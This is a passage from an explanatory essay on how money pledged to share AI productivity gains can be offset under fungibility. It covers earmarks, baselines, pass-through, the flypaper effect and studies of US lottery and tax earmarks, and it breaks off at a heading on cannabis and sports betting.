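# Why pledges to share AI productivity gains may fail under fungibility

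## What does it mean to say that pledged money is fungible?

Money is fungible, which means that one dollar can replace another. Money reserved for one purpose can therefore free unreserved money for other uses. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year on schools. The legislature passes a new tax, reserves the $20 million it raises for schools, and then moves $15 million of the old money to roads. The state has kept its promise, since every dollar of the new tax went to schools, but school spending has risen by only $5 million, to $105 million.

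Promises to share the gains from artificial intelligence can be offset in the same way. An AI company can pledge a share of its profits or give away some of its own stock. A government can tax AI companies and reserve the proceeds for a stated use, or it can set up a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund that works for citizens or public purposes. A tax can also feed a fund, as in the US Senate bill described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) notes that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have floated policy ideas of their own. Under any of these arrangements, the intended recipients could get the money on schedule and still have little more than they would have had anyway.

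### The terms

An *earmark* is a rule that reserves a stream of revenue, such as the $20 million in the school example, for a stated purpose. The *baseline* is what the state would have spent on schools without the earmark, assumed in the example to be $100 million. *Additionality* is the amount by which spending exceeds the baseline, here $5 million. *Supplanting* means replacing existing funding with the new money, as the state did with $15 million. If it had left that funding alone, the earmark would have supplemented school funding by the full $20 million.

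*Pass-through* puts the result on a scale that works for pledges of any size. It is the rise in spending on the purpose for each earmarked or pledged dollar:

pass-through = (spending with the earmark − baseline) ÷ earmark = (105 − 100) ÷ 20 = 0.25

So each earmarked dollar bought 25 cents of extra schooling. Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *The Effects of Dedicating Tax Revenues*, give a starker case, in which a $50 earmark is added to $100 of existing school money and the legislature withdraws $50 of the old money. Total spending stays at $100, so pass-through is zero. They explain that standard theory predicts an earmarked dollar will have the same effect on a budget as an unlabeled one. Real budgets often depart from that prediction. Economists have found that money given for a purpose raises spending on it more than an equal rise in general income would, and they call this the *flypaper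 effect*.

People who work with budgets know this well. *Education Finance* (Byrne, 2025), a briefing for Vermont legislators on the state's general, education and transportation funds, has one slide headed "Money is Fungible" and another that reads "We talk about funds as if they are silos".

Fungibility is not bad in itself. In *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, the World Bank economists Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1999) imagine a donor who pays for a primary school that the recipient government would have built anyway. The aid in effect finances whatever the government does with the money it saved, which might be another programme or a tax cut. This hardly matters if the donor and government want the same things. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the government spends the money on "pyramids or health clinics". But if money pledged to workers who lose their jobs ends up paying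 for clinics, those workers do not benefit, even though someone else does.

### Why nobody can observe the baseline

The baseline is what the state would have spent without the earmark, so it can't be observed. Last year's spending is the obvious substitute, but it can be badly wrong. The state's books show that school spending rose from $100 million to $105 million, but not what the legislature would have spent with no new tax. If it would have spent $104 million to keep up with wages, the earmark added $1 million and pass-through is 0.05. If a recession would have forced a cut to $90 million, the earmark added $15 million and pass-through is 0.75.

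This is an old complaint about school earmarks. Education Week (1987) reported on a study that called guarantees against supplanting "usually ineffective", because inflation raises spending every year and nobody can tell whether the earmark added anything to the increase. These guarantees were *maintenance-of-effort rules*, which require the recipient to keep its own spending at or above a set level. A rule requiring the state to spend at least $100 million of its own money would have stopped the transfer to roads, but the legislature could still have skipped the $4 million increase it would otherwise have made.

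Governments still estimate baselines, because they can't judge a proposal without one. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses "business as usual" to mean the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. Officials must include that option in the shortlist as the benchmark for the others. The manual also says that appraisal rests on assumptions about the future that may not come true.

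The charity evaluator GiveWell's ratings can depend heavily on its guesses about fungibility. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* considers a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. It puts the chance that another large malaria funder would pay if GiveWell did not at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. If the other funder would have covered the whole cost, those chances imply an expected pass-through of about 0.8 in Sokoto and 0.35 in Togo. This difference is one important reason GiveWell rates the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses".

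A related problem arises when a gift to one programme frees a charity's general funds for its other programmes. Joshi, writing for the charity analysts SoGive, put the right adjustment somewhere between 1 and 100 percent, and SoGive used 10 percent as a placeholder.

Evidence from cases where the money never came can improve these guesses. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) used bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. Other funders had paid for some of them, which suggested that the foundation's money sometimes displaced theirs. Research on earmarks and grants similarly compares places or years with the money to those without it. Such comparisons can give a credible average across many cases, but there may be no comparable case for a single pledge by a single company.

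Writing a baseline year into a pledge helps less than one might expect. At the 2021 climate summit, rich countries pledged to at least double their finance for climate adaptation from 2019 levels by 2025. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), a 2024 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said the doubling was on track, while a report from within the UN climate process showed how hard it was to establish the 2019 level.

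### Why the accounts do not settle the matter

A dispute in Los Angeles shows why a ledger can't establish whether new money added to existing spending. In 2022 California voters approved Proposition 28, which provides about $1 billion a year for arts teaching in public schools and forbids schools to use it to replace existing arts funding. Austin Beutner, who wrote the measure and once ran the Los Angeles school district, sued the district in February 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD misused millions in taxpayer-approved money meant for arts education, suit alleges* (2025), officials had acknowledged in an internal memo that new arts money replaced existing funding for 167 of 227 elementary arts instructors in 2023–24. The memo did not describe where the old money went. A ledger would correctly show Proposition 28 money paying those 167 instructors.

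The district denies supplanting and cites its own figures. The memo put arts-related spending at $74.7 million in 2022–23 and $206.2 million a year later. The rise of $131.5 million, against about $77 million of Proposition 28 money, gives a pass-through of 1.7 at face value. The state education department agreed with the district that the test applies to the district's total, not to each school. But the total included field trips that a different state programme had paid for, some of them to amusement parks and professional sporting events. The staffing figures are also doubtful. The memo counted five high school arts teachers in 2022–23, while the district gave the newspaper a figure of 918 for the same year. The plaintiffs focus on individual schools and list 37 elementary schools where arts money stayed flat or fell.

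So the answer depends on whether one totals spending by school or across the district, and on what counts as art. Neither is really an accounting question. The case was still pending in September 2026, and the governor had just signed a law to clarify the rules, according to *Some California schools were confused about K-12 arts funding* (Jones, 2026). LAist's *California schools are sitting on arts money* reports that the law addresses, among other things, whether donations from band boosters count as part of a school's existing arts budget. Four years after the vote, then, schools had still been unsure what the baseline included.

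A broad purpose can also hide substitution within it. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* summarises a study of US states that reserved lottery money for higher education. Appropriations for higher education rose by about 5 percent, but need-based student aid fell by about 12 percent. Someone who looked only at appropriations would conclude that the earmark had worked and miss the loss to poorer students.

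Inspecting what the money bought does not help either. Devarajan and colleagues quote a World Bank official who said in 1947 that when the Bank thinks it is financing a power station, "it is really financing a brothel". The power station may run perfectly, but if the government would have built it anyway, its rate of return does not show what the loan achieved.

### Substitution by the giver and by the recipient

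In the school example, one legislature both raises and spends the money. When a pledge comes from outside, two parties can each substitute separately.

*Donor-side substitution* is a fall in the giver's other contributions that offsets the pledged money. Climate aid is a large example. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, and negotiators agreed that the finance should be "new and additional", though some donors dispute what that phrase means. Eco-Business' *Rich countries met US$100 billion climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’* reports that public climate finance reached $94.2 billion in 2022, while total aid had grown by only $67.2 billion since 2009. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reasons that the remaining $27 billion must have come out of existing aid. If the 2009 level of aid is the baseline, donor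 pass-through was about 0.71. That figure is probably too high, because the growth in aid also included help for Ukraine and the cost of housing refugees. Joe Thwaites, a climate-finance advocate, points out that some of the shifting may have done good, for example where donors moved money from fossil fuels to clean energy.

*Recipient-side substitution* occurs when the recipient of pledged money, or a government, spends less of its own money on the same purpose once the pledged money arrives. Evidence in *Federal-Aid Highways*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), suggests that states and localities use federal road grants to replace money they would otherwise have spent on roads.

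When the two happen in sequence, the losses multiply:

extra spending = pledge × donor pass-through × recipient pass-through

Suppose a company pledges $10 billion for job retraining but cuts $2 billion from what it would otherwise have given to retraining. The field receives $8 billion of new money, so donor pass-through is 0.8. The government then cuts its own retraining budget by 40 cents for each new dollar, or $3.2 billion in total, so recipient pass-through is 0.6.

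$10 billion × 0.8 × 0.6 = $4.8 billion

More than half the pledge has gone elsewhere, although each party kept back less than half of the money it handled. The company can truthfully report paying $10 billion, and the retraining agencies can truthfully report spending it on retraining.

The formula assumes that the government reacts to the net new money, but legislators may well react to the announced amount instead. If they cut 40 cents for each dollar of the $10 billion announced, they withdraw $4 billion, and the extra spending drops to $4 billion. Other donors may also give less, as GiveWell expects in Togo, and the formula would need another factor for their response.

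Factors can also exceed one. GiveWell uses "leverage" to describe cases where a grant draws in money that would not otherwise have come. Its example is a drug company that donates medicine only because someone else has paid to deliver it. A recipient pass-through of 1.2 would turn the company's $8 billion into $9.6 billion. How often either factor falls below one, and by how much, has to be measured.

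### Other ways for a pledge to fail

Reallocation is easy to confuse with plainer failures such as open default, in which the giver does not pay. The climate pledge failed this way at first. Donors raised $83.3 billion in 2020, when $100 billion was due, and everyone could see the gap. Two years later the reported total passed the target, at $115.9 billion, with the help of relabelled aid, which was harder to see than the earlier shortfall.

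Bad investments and waste are separate problems from fungibility. A company can hand over shares in good faith and the shares can collapse, or a public fund can buy the wrong assets. The money then grows less than people expected, whether or not anyone cuts another budget. Waste happens later, when the money is spent. All $20 million of a school earmark could add to existing funding but go on equipment that nobody uses. Pass-through would still be 1, because it measures spending on the purpose, not how much good the spending does.

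Money can also go unspent. LAist reports that dozens of California districts returned their Proposition 28 money to the state because they feared spending it incorrectly and getting sued. Their students gained nothing from the money, even though no one had diverted it.

These failures call for different remedies. A binding contract addresses default because a court can order the company to pay what it promised. It doesn't prevent a company from paying in full and reducing its other giving, unless the contract covers that giving too.

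## When should a label on money change how it is spent?

Suppose a government receives money that it may spend only on schools, and it obeys the rule. The rule changes its spending only if, without it, the government would have spent less than that amount on schools. A simple budget model shows when this happens and how much schools gain.

### The budget model

Let Y be the government's general revenue, which it can spend on anything, and let s be the share of its total budget that it likes to spend on schools. Without an earmark it spends sY on them. An earmark of L raises the total budget to Y + L, so the government now wants to spend s(Y + L) on schools. The rule adds one restriction: school spending cannot be less than L. Therefore:

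school spending = s(Y + L) or L, whichever is larger

If Y = 100 and s = 0.25, baseline school spending is 25. An earmark of 5 raises the total budget to 105, of which the government wants to spend 26.25 on schools. That is far more than 5, so the earmark rule doesn't constrain the government. It puts the 5 into schools, adds 21.25 of general revenue instead of the usual 25, and spends the other 3.75 elsewhere. Schools gain sL, or 1.25, for a pass-through of 0.25, the same as from an unlabelled gift of 5.

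If the earmark is 40 instead, the total budget is 140. The government would choose to spend 35 on schools, but the rule requires 40. It withdraws all 25 of the general revenue it had been spending on schools, and still spends 5 more on them than it wants to. Economists say that such an earmark *binds*. School spending rises by 15, so pass-through is 0.375. An unlabelled gift of 40 would have produced 10 of that increase, and the label accounts for the other 5.

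The earmark starts to bind when L exceeds s(Y + L), or equivalently sY ÷ (1 − s), which is about 33.3 here. The threshold is higher than the baseline of 25 because the new money also makes the government richer. Above the threshold, each further dollar adds a dollar to school spending because the government has no general revenue left in schools to withdraw.

| Earmark | Spending the government would choose | Actual spending | Rise over baseline | Pass-through | Part of the rise due to the label |
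|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.25 | 26.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40 | 35 | 40 | 15 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 50 |

Pass-through can be above zero even when money is fully fungible. The $50 school earmark in Crowley and Hoffer's example adds nothing only if the government wants no more schooling as its budget grows. A government that spends a quarter of every dollar on schools will spend a quarter of the earmarked dollar on them too, so a pass-through of 0.25 doesn't show that the label did anything. The better test compares a labelled dollar with an unlabelled one, as *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) did for US state lotteries.

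Many earmarks are too small to constrain spending. Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, points out that states generally spend far more on education than their lotteries raise for it, so conventional theory implies that the label should have no effect. Bös (1999), in *Earmarked Taxation*, gives the example of Austria's 1998 budget, in which earmarked revenue covered only 118 million of the 618 million schillings of environmental spending. The government could therefore have offset the earmark by withdrawing other money.

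Whether an earmark binds depends on its size relative to what the government would otherwise spend on the purpose, so a very large windfall could bind where a small one does not. Suppose the government spends 1 percent of its budget of 100 on job retraining. Earmarking a windfall of 5 for retraining raises that spending from 1 to 5, whereas without the earmark the government would have chosen 1.05. Pass-through is 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the same sum earmarked for schools. Under this model, an AI company that wanted its label to matter would choose a narrow purpose that the government barely funds. The purpose would have to stay narrow, because officials could weaken the constraint by counting related programmes as retraining.

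A binding earmark can also stop binding when general revenue grows. The school earmark of 40 binds when general revenue is 100, but at 120 the government would choose to spend 40 on schools anyway. Governments can also change the rule. Bös describes a German state tax on water users that was meant to compensate farmers for losses from environmental restrictions. When the tax raised more than the compensation cost, the state abandoned the earmark. Swiss law instead puts any surplus from fuel taxes into an account for later transport spending.

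### Why money may stick to its label

The model assumes that the government spends everything it receives, but a government could also cut taxes. Suppose it receives an earmark of 5, uses 4.5 for a tax cut and keeps 0.5 in the budget. School spending then rises by 0.125, so pass-through is 0.025.

*The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) explains that, in standard theory, an unconditional federal grant should raise a state's spending by only as much as an equal rise in local incomes would. For most states, that is 5 to 10 percent of the grant. Politicians have long expected more. When Congress decided in 1835 to distribute a federal surplus among the states, Senator Henry Clay, whom the paper quotes, predicted that the money would in time pay for "every desirable object of improvement". He did not expect the states to return most of it to taxpayers.

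The data were closer to Clay's view. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008), a survey, reports that James Henderson and Edward Gramlich found in the late 1960s that an extra dollar of personal income raised local government spending by 2 to 5 cents, while a dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a full dollar. In theory, grants should have had the smaller effect. A voter with a tax base at 80 percent of the local average would get only 80 cents of each dollar the government returned as a tax cut, so a grant dollar is worth 80 cents of income to that voter. Gramlich's colleague Arthur Okun named the puzzle the flypaper effect because money seemed to stick where it hit.

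Officials can use an unlabelled grant to cut taxes instead of spending it. With a school grant, they can also move other school money to roads. A pledge for a particular purpose works only if officials do neither, but many studies measure only one of the two. *Dollars, Desks, and Development* (Combs and Afonso, 2025) looked for both in North Carolina, where the state shares out sales tax revenue earmarked for purposes that include schools. It found a considerable flypaper effect, which is the tendency of money to stay where it is sent.

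Part of the effect could be a statistical mistake. Researchers have sometimes counted grants that match local spending as lump sums, even though matching makes each extra school or road cheaper to the locality. Places that win grants may also have already wanted to spend more. Inman describes work by Brian Knight in which legislators compete for federal highway money, and those whose states value roads most make the best offers. Their states would have spent heavily on roads anyway, so a simple comparison overstates the grant's effect. Inman concludes that the effect remains after correcting for these problems.

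Grant money can also stay in the public budget without any mistake by voters or officials. Taxes discourage work and investment, and the damage grows as rates rise. A grant lets a government lower its tax rate, so raising the next dollar of revenue does less damage. *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds and the Flypaper Effect* (2009) shows that even a government acting purely in its residents' interest would then spend more out of a grant than out of a rise in private income. This helps explain why money stays in the public budget, but not why school money stays in schools.

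Mental accounting could explain both. People often treat money differently depending on which pot it came from, as when a family leaves its holiday savings alone while paying interest on a credit card. Hines and Thaler suggest that voters keep a "public" budget separate from their private one. They also review studies that find similar behaviour in firms, so company budgets may not be fully fungible either. Inman doubts that mental accounts fully explain the pattern. In a study of New York school districts, those with more than 20,000 students spent every aid dollar, while smaller districts treated aid much like private income. A habit of mind should have appeared in small districts too. Inman thinks a political explanation is better, in which citizens can't write a complete contract with the officials who spend their money and larger governments are harder to hold to account.

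If the problem is controlling officials, a named fund might help, because voters can see what it is for and ask where the money went. Inman reports that in Uganda only 15 cents of each dollar the central government allocated to local schools reached them, and district officials kept the rest. After reforms publicised the allocations and gave village councils power to monitor the spending, 85 cents arrived. But those officials were taking the school money itself, and it is much harder to catch a legislature that withdraws other money from schools.

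Labels also may not make voters more watchful. In an experiment in Ghana, the political scientist Ahrenshop showed citizens randomly chosen proposals for using extra tax revenue and asked whether they intended to engage politically. Earmarking produced no more pressure for accountability than general taxation did. The experiment tested the idea directly, but it measured intentions, so it can't rule out an effect on what people do once a fund exists.

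Agencies and interest groups have stronger reasons to watch the budget than ordinary voters do. A school agency knows what it received last year, and the people who campaigned for an earmark may sue over it, as the measure's own author did in Los Angeles. Legislators who want to move $15 million of existing school money to roads must propose a visible cut and defend it against everyone who would lose. It is easier to leave that money alone for a year or two and then let it grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. An earmark should therefore raise spending on its stated purpose at first, and the effect should fade. Inman cites one study of federal school grants that found this pattern, with a full effect in the first year and almost none after three. Other studies he reviews found effects that lasted.

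### Buchanan's case for earmarking

In the budget model, an earmark can only hinder the government. This was the traditional view in public finance, which assumed that a single well-informed planner chose all taxes and spending. Such a planner gains nothing from a rule that forces spending up to 40 when 35 would be better. In 1963 the economist James Buchanan analyzed earmarks from the taxpayer's side and concluded that they can be useful.

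In Bös's summary of the argument, a budget authority under general funding first decides how to divide the money between two services. The median voter, whose preference decides a majority vote, then chooses only the total, and so has to buy the services as a bundle. If each service has its own tax, the voter can choose the amount of each.

Buchanan later worked through an example with fire and police services. A voter would ideally spend $40, with $16 for fire protection and $24 for police. If the authority splits the budget equally, the voter's preferred total rises to about $44.87. Each service then gets roughly $22.43, which is much more than the voter wants for fire protection and slightly less than they want for police. If the authority gives 70 percent to the police, the preferred total falls to about $35. Bundling the services can therefore make government larger or smaller, but either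 way it leaves this voter worse off than separate taxes would.

In this account, earmarking is a bargain in which voters agree to a tax because they know what it will buy, and the government gets revenue that they might have refused to provide for general spending. *The broken bridge of public finance* traces the idea to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted every spending proposal to come with its own source of revenue so that politicians would face the cost of what they proposed.

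The bargain depends on the special tax paying for the whole service, as it does in Buchanan's model. The Austrian environmental earmark did not meet this condition. When the tax covers the full cost, there is no general revenue to withdraw, and a vote on the tax is also a vote on the amount of the service. When an earmark covers a fifth of the cost, legislators still decide the total, even though voters decide the tax. Bös also objects that the agency that organises the vote and writes the proposal has interests of its own. Even a well-run vote gives only the median voter exactly the amount they want.

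### Earmarks as a way to raise general revenue

Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, argue that politicians may find earmarks useful because the money is fungible. They draw on the "Leviathan" model, which Buchanan developed with Geoffrey Brennan and which assumes that a government tries to become as large as it can. In this model, voters resist general tax increases but will accept a tax for schools or roads. Officials therefore propose a school tax, withdraw general revenue from schools once it passes, and spend that revenue on things voters would not have agreed to fund directly. *Financing Transportation Through Local Sales Taxes* describes a strict version in which an earmarked tax can add nothing to spending on its stated purpose.

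The theory would help explain some odd pairings of taxes and spending. A fuel tax that pays for roads fits Buchanan's bargain fairly well, since drivers pay for something they use. But in 2005 Alabama reserved 40 percent of its beer tax for schools and higher education, and Crowley and Hoffer see no reason why beer drinkers should benefit from education more than anyone else. A more plausible reason for the label is that schools are popular.

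However, an earmark can win support for a tax without deceiving voters. The Tax Policy Center's *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?* recommends earmarks partly because they could help legislators make the case for higher taxes and partly because they show the public what the taxes pay for. Whether voters have been misled depends on what happens to the rest of the budget afterwards.

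### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly on where an extra earmarked dollar ends up. The table assumes the government does not use the money to cut other taxes.

| Account | Spending on the stated purpose | Other public spending |
|---|---|---|
| Budget model, earmark does not bind | Rises by s, as it would with an unlabelled dollar | Rises by 1 − s |
| Budget model, earmark already binds | Rises by a full dollar | Does not change |
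| Labels stick because of habit, monitoring or lobbying | Rises by more than s, perhaps only for a few years | Rises by less than 1 − s |
| Buchanan's bargain, with the tax as the only funding | Rises by about a dollar | Changes little |
| Crowley and Hoffer's theory | Rises little or not at all | Rises by most of the dollar |

Crowley and Hoffer designed their test around these differences. They estimated separately how earmarked revenue affected spending on the stated purpose, spending on everything else, and total spending in 49 US states. Total spending is the least informative of the three because it would also rise under Buchanan's bargain, in which voters approve a new tax to get more of a service. Evidence that earmarked taxes are easier to pass would also do little to distinguish the two accounts, since both imply it.

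A rise in other spending is better evidence against Buchanan's bargain, but it doesn't establish the motive that Crowley and Hoffer propose. In the budget model with s = 0.25, a government that divides its budget as usual, without meaning to deceive anyone, also spends 75 cents of each earmarked dollar on other things. To support the Leviathan account over the budget model, a study would need to show that schools gained less from an earmarked dollar than from an unlabelled one, or that legislators turned to earmarks where voters had blocked general tax increases.

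## Do earmarked taxes and lottery profits raise spending on their stated purpose?

US state lotteries are close to a fair test of earmarking. Some states reserve their lottery profits for schools and others put them in the general fund, so researchers can compare the effects of earmarked and unearmarked money from similar sources. Two such comparisons found that earmarking raised school spending, but by well under a dollar for each dollar earmarked. Other researchers found no increase, sometimes in the same states.

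### Labelled and unlabelled lottery dollars

Evans and Zhang followed lottery states over a number of years. Of the 38 states with lotteries, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. In those states, 50 to 70 cents of each lottery dollar reached local school districts. In states that put the profits in the general fund, each lottery dollar raised state funding for schools by about 30 cents. Earmarking therefore seems to have added 20 to 40 cents. Evans and Zhang found that less than the full dollar reached schools, but they claimed only a "high likelihood" that earmarking did more for schools than not earmarking.

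Districts can also offset some of the money by collecting less in local taxes when they receive more state aid. Evans and Zhang found that districts spent at least 80 percent of the lottery money they received on schools. Multiplying the shares passed on at the state and local stages gives a pass-through of at least 0.40 (0.50 × 0.8) at the low end of their estimates and at least 0.56 (0.70 × 0.8) at the high end.

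Novarro found a similar result. A lottery dollar earmarked for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than an unearmarked dollar did, and by 60 cents more than a dollar earmarked for another purpose. *Convergence In State And Local Spending On Education* (Pjesky 2013) cites a later version of her work, which puts the underlying increases in education spending at 79 cents per dollar from an education lottery and 43 cents per dollar from any other lottery.

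Schools gained 30 cents from each unlabelled lottery dollar, as the budget model predicts for a state that prefers to spend about 30 percent of its budget on education. Crowley and Hoffer found almost the same figure using different data from 49 states, where an extra dollar of state-raised revenue not earmarked for education was associated with 30 cents more education spending. States thus seem to treat unlabelled lottery money like any other state revenue, and a study that reports only total pass-through also attributes those 30 cents to the label.

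### Studies that found little or no gain

Many earlier researchers compared school spending before and after a lottery began. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker (2007) review this work in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures* and describe a general consensus that earmarking adds little or nothing to education budgets. Borg and Mason (1990) studied five states with education lotteries and seven with no lottery. Adjusted for inflation and enrolment, school spending had been flat in New Hampshire since its lottery began and had fallen in Illinois and Michigan. Stark, Wood and Honeyman (1993) forecast what school spending in Florida would have been without the lottery. Local spending matched the forecast and state spending fell short of it, so the state legislature seems to have substituted lottery money for other school funding.

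These studies disagree about individual states. Spindler (1995) found that Ohio's lottery money was not very fungible, but Garrett (2001) found that it did not raise education spending. Spindler, like Borg and Mason, found that New Hampshire's lottery did nothing for schools, but Pantuosco and colleagues found a clear gain in New Hampshire and in no other earmarking state.

Pantuosco and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by matching neighbouring states. They followed 12 states in five regions from 1984 to 2001, with at least one state in each region that earmarked its lottery revenue for schools and one that put it in the general fund. In the earmarking states, a 10 percent rise in lottery revenue was associated with a 0.7 percent rise in state school spending, which was not statistically significant. In the general-fund states, the associated rise was 1.4 percent, which was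 significant. They concluded that earmarking "has no practical impact on budget allocations".

Their figures can't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a lottery pays for 7 percent of a state's school spending. If lottery revenue grows by 10 percent and every extra dollar reaches schools, school spending rises by 0.7 percent, which is exactly the estimate for the earmarking states. The margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 1.7 percent, so the result is compatible with both zero and full pass-through. The gap between the two groups of states could also easily be due to chance. The estimate for the general-fund states is too large for lottery revenue to explain, because even at full pass-through the lottery would have to pay for 14 percent of school spending. Something else was probably raising both lottery sales and school budgets.

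An earmark might make voters watch school spending more closely, so legislators gain more by raising it. Or it might convince voters that the state has already taken care of schools, so legislators can spend elsewhere without losing support. Pantuosco and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for their results, but say that the results don't prove it and might be a statistical anomaly.

### Georgia

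Georgia is the usual example of an earmark that worked. When its lottery began in 1993, the state promised to spend the proceeds on new, highly visible programmes: HOPE scholarships for college students with good grades, pre-kindergarten classes and classroom technology. Because the programmes were new, legislators had no existing funding to withdraw from them.

Dee, in *Lotteries, litigation, and education finance*, compared school districts in Georgia, Tennessee and South Carolina between fiscal 1990 and 1995. Tennessee was a useful comparison because its supreme court ruled the state's school funding unconstitutional in 1993, and the state responded with $1 billion of new aid over five years, paid for largely by a half-cent rise in the sales tax. State aid and district spending rose in both Georgia and Tennessee, and the poorest districts received the most. Spending on targeted items such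 as teaching and equipment also rose, but a significant part of the money went to support services and other things neither state had clearly targeted. Dee judged Georgia's earmarking more effective than Tennessee's approach, "perhaps" because it paid for new and visible programmes.

Lauth and Robbins (2002), in *The Georgia Lottery and State Appropriations for Education*, compared spending before and after the lottery and concluded that the state had not cut other education funding enough to cancel out the lottery money. They credit the design of the lottery-funded programmes, a governor committed to adding to existing funds, and a budget process that showed where lottery money went at each stage. They also credit Georgia's fairly strong economy, which meant legislators had no need to take money from schools.

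Nobody has separated these explanations. If Georgia's programmes and open budget protected the lottery money, another state could adopt them, but if the economy did, the protection might disappear in the next recession. Dee's comparison with neighbouring states helps a little, since they shared some of the region's growth, but the data stop about two years after the lottery began and cover no downturn.

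Campbell (2003), another study that Pantuosco and colleagues review, found that the lottery raised local spending per school pupil in Georgia by only a "negligible" amount. This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to, because much of the lottery money goes to HOPE scholarships for college and to pre-kindergarten, and so would not show up in spending on school pupils.

### Gains and losses within education

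An earmark for "education" lets legislators choose which students benefit. Ohio, Michigan and Missouri all earmarked their lotteries for schools, but Pantuosco and colleagues found that growth in lottery revenue was associated with growth in spending on universities and colleges. The earmarks succeeded if "education" includes higher education, but the study detected no gain for schoolchildren.

*Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky, 2020) studied lotteries earmarked for higher education, which 25 states had adopted by 2009. Using data on all 50 states from 1990 to 2009, it compared the change in states that adopted an earmark with the change over the same years in states that did not (a difference-in-differences design). Adoption was followed by a 5 percent rise in state appropriations for higher education, which began in the second year. Brookings reports that appropriations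 still rose after the researchers subtracted lottery money and other non-tax revenue, so states do not seem to have replaced tax money with lottery money.

Student aid changed much more. Merit-based aid, which rewards grades or test scores, rose by 135 percent, while need-based aid fell by 12 percent. These percentages apply to different starting amounts. Suppose a state spent $20 million on merit aid and $100 million on need-based aid. Merit aid would rise to $47 million and need-based aid would fall to $88 million. Total aid would rise from $120 million to $135 million, so a legislator could truthfully say that the lottery had increased student aid.

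Poorer students receive less need-based aid under this arrangement. Lower-income households also spend a larger share of their income on lottery tickets and get a smaller share of the benefits, according to research that Pantuosco and colleagues review. Bell and colleagues did not test why states shifted the money, but they suggest that legislators may have been responding to affluent voters, who tend to prefer merit aid.

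### Private donors also cut back

Private donors, as well as legislators, can withdraw money. The economist Daniel Jones found in *Education's gambling problem* that private donations to education fall when a state introduces an education lottery. In a summary of the work, he puts the fall in total donations to education-related organisations at 7 to 8 percent. The average donor cut back by 20 to 30 percent, but much of the money comes from very wealthy people, whose giving changed less.

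Donors seem to have been reacting to the lottery's education label. Most of the drop came from people who never played the lottery, so they were not spending their donations on tickets instead. Gifts to other causes did not change, and lotteries that supported something other than education had no effect on education giving. Donations fell most in states that advertised their lotteries heavily and in states where voters had approved the lottery directly.

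The loss in donations could be large compared with lottery revenue. Jones notes that Americans gave $40 billion to education in 2011, roughly twice the revenue from state lotteries. If the same ratio held in a state with an education lottery, a 7.5 percent fall in donations would cancel 15 cents of every lottery dollar (0.075 × 2). That would reduce Evans and Zhang's range from 50 to 70 cents to 35 to 55 cents. Jones also found no evidence that states significantly raised their own education spending, so total funding for education may have fallen.

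### Earmarked taxes

Crowley and Hoffer estimated the effects of 15 kinds of tax earmark, using budgets from 1988, 1993 and 2005. Eight had no detectable effect on spending for their stated purpose. Two were associated with lower spending, and five with higher spending.

Sales taxes earmarked for education fit Crowley and Hoffer's theory. Each earmarked dollar was associated with 23 cents more education spending, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 73 cents more spending on everything else. They take this as evidence that states use popular labels to raise money for general purposes. But each unearmarked dollar was associated with 30 cents more for education and 56 cents more for everything else, and the differences between the two kinds of dollar are within the margin of error. Earmarking may therefore not have changed how the money was spent, as in the budget model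 when the earmark doesn't bind.

Earmarking was more effective for income taxes dedicated to education, where each dollar raised education spending by 56 cents. It was also more effective for sales taxes dedicated to local governments, where each dollar raised spending on them by 83 cents, compared with 13 cents for a dollar that wasn't earmarked.

Some of the other estimates can't be taken literally. Each dollar of alcohol tax earmarked for education was associated with $15.27 more education spending, and each dollar of earmarked corporate income tax with $1.83 less. Legislators are unlikely to add $14 of other money for every dollar of alcohol tax. More likely, the states that earmark their alcohol taxes differ from other states in ways the estimates don't account for. Crowley and Hoffer adjusted for differences between regions but not for every lasting difference between individual states,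 so earmarks could look effective in a state that has always made schools a priority. The results were largely consistent when they reran the estimates using only states with a given earmark, but the implausible figures are still a reason to doubt the others.

Road taxes are even harder to study this way. In 2005 every state earmarked some of its fuel tax for roads, and the median state earmarked 95.9 percent, so there was little variation to compare. Crowley and Hoffer found no detectable effect. Nesbit and Kraft (2009), an earlier study they review, found that each earmarked dollar raised highway spending by about a dollar.

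The largest credible-looking estimate comes from a study of local transport taxes. Afonso (2015), in *Leviathan or Flypaper*, studied the extra sales taxes that some US counties and cities charge to pay for transport. For each dollar the taxes raised, transport spending rose by $1.76 and other spending fell by 73 cents. Local governments had apparently added about 75 cents to each earmarked dollar by taking it from other services, which is the reverse of supplanting. One possible reason is that places adopt these taxes when they have already decided to build something, so transport spending would have risen somewhat without the earmark.

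The size of an earmark may also matter. Combs and Afonso found that counties receiving larger transfers from North Carolina's pool of earmarked sales tax were more likely to spend more on the intended programmes. The budget model gives a reason to expect this, because a larger earmark leaves less existing money to withdraw.

### Cannabis and sports betting

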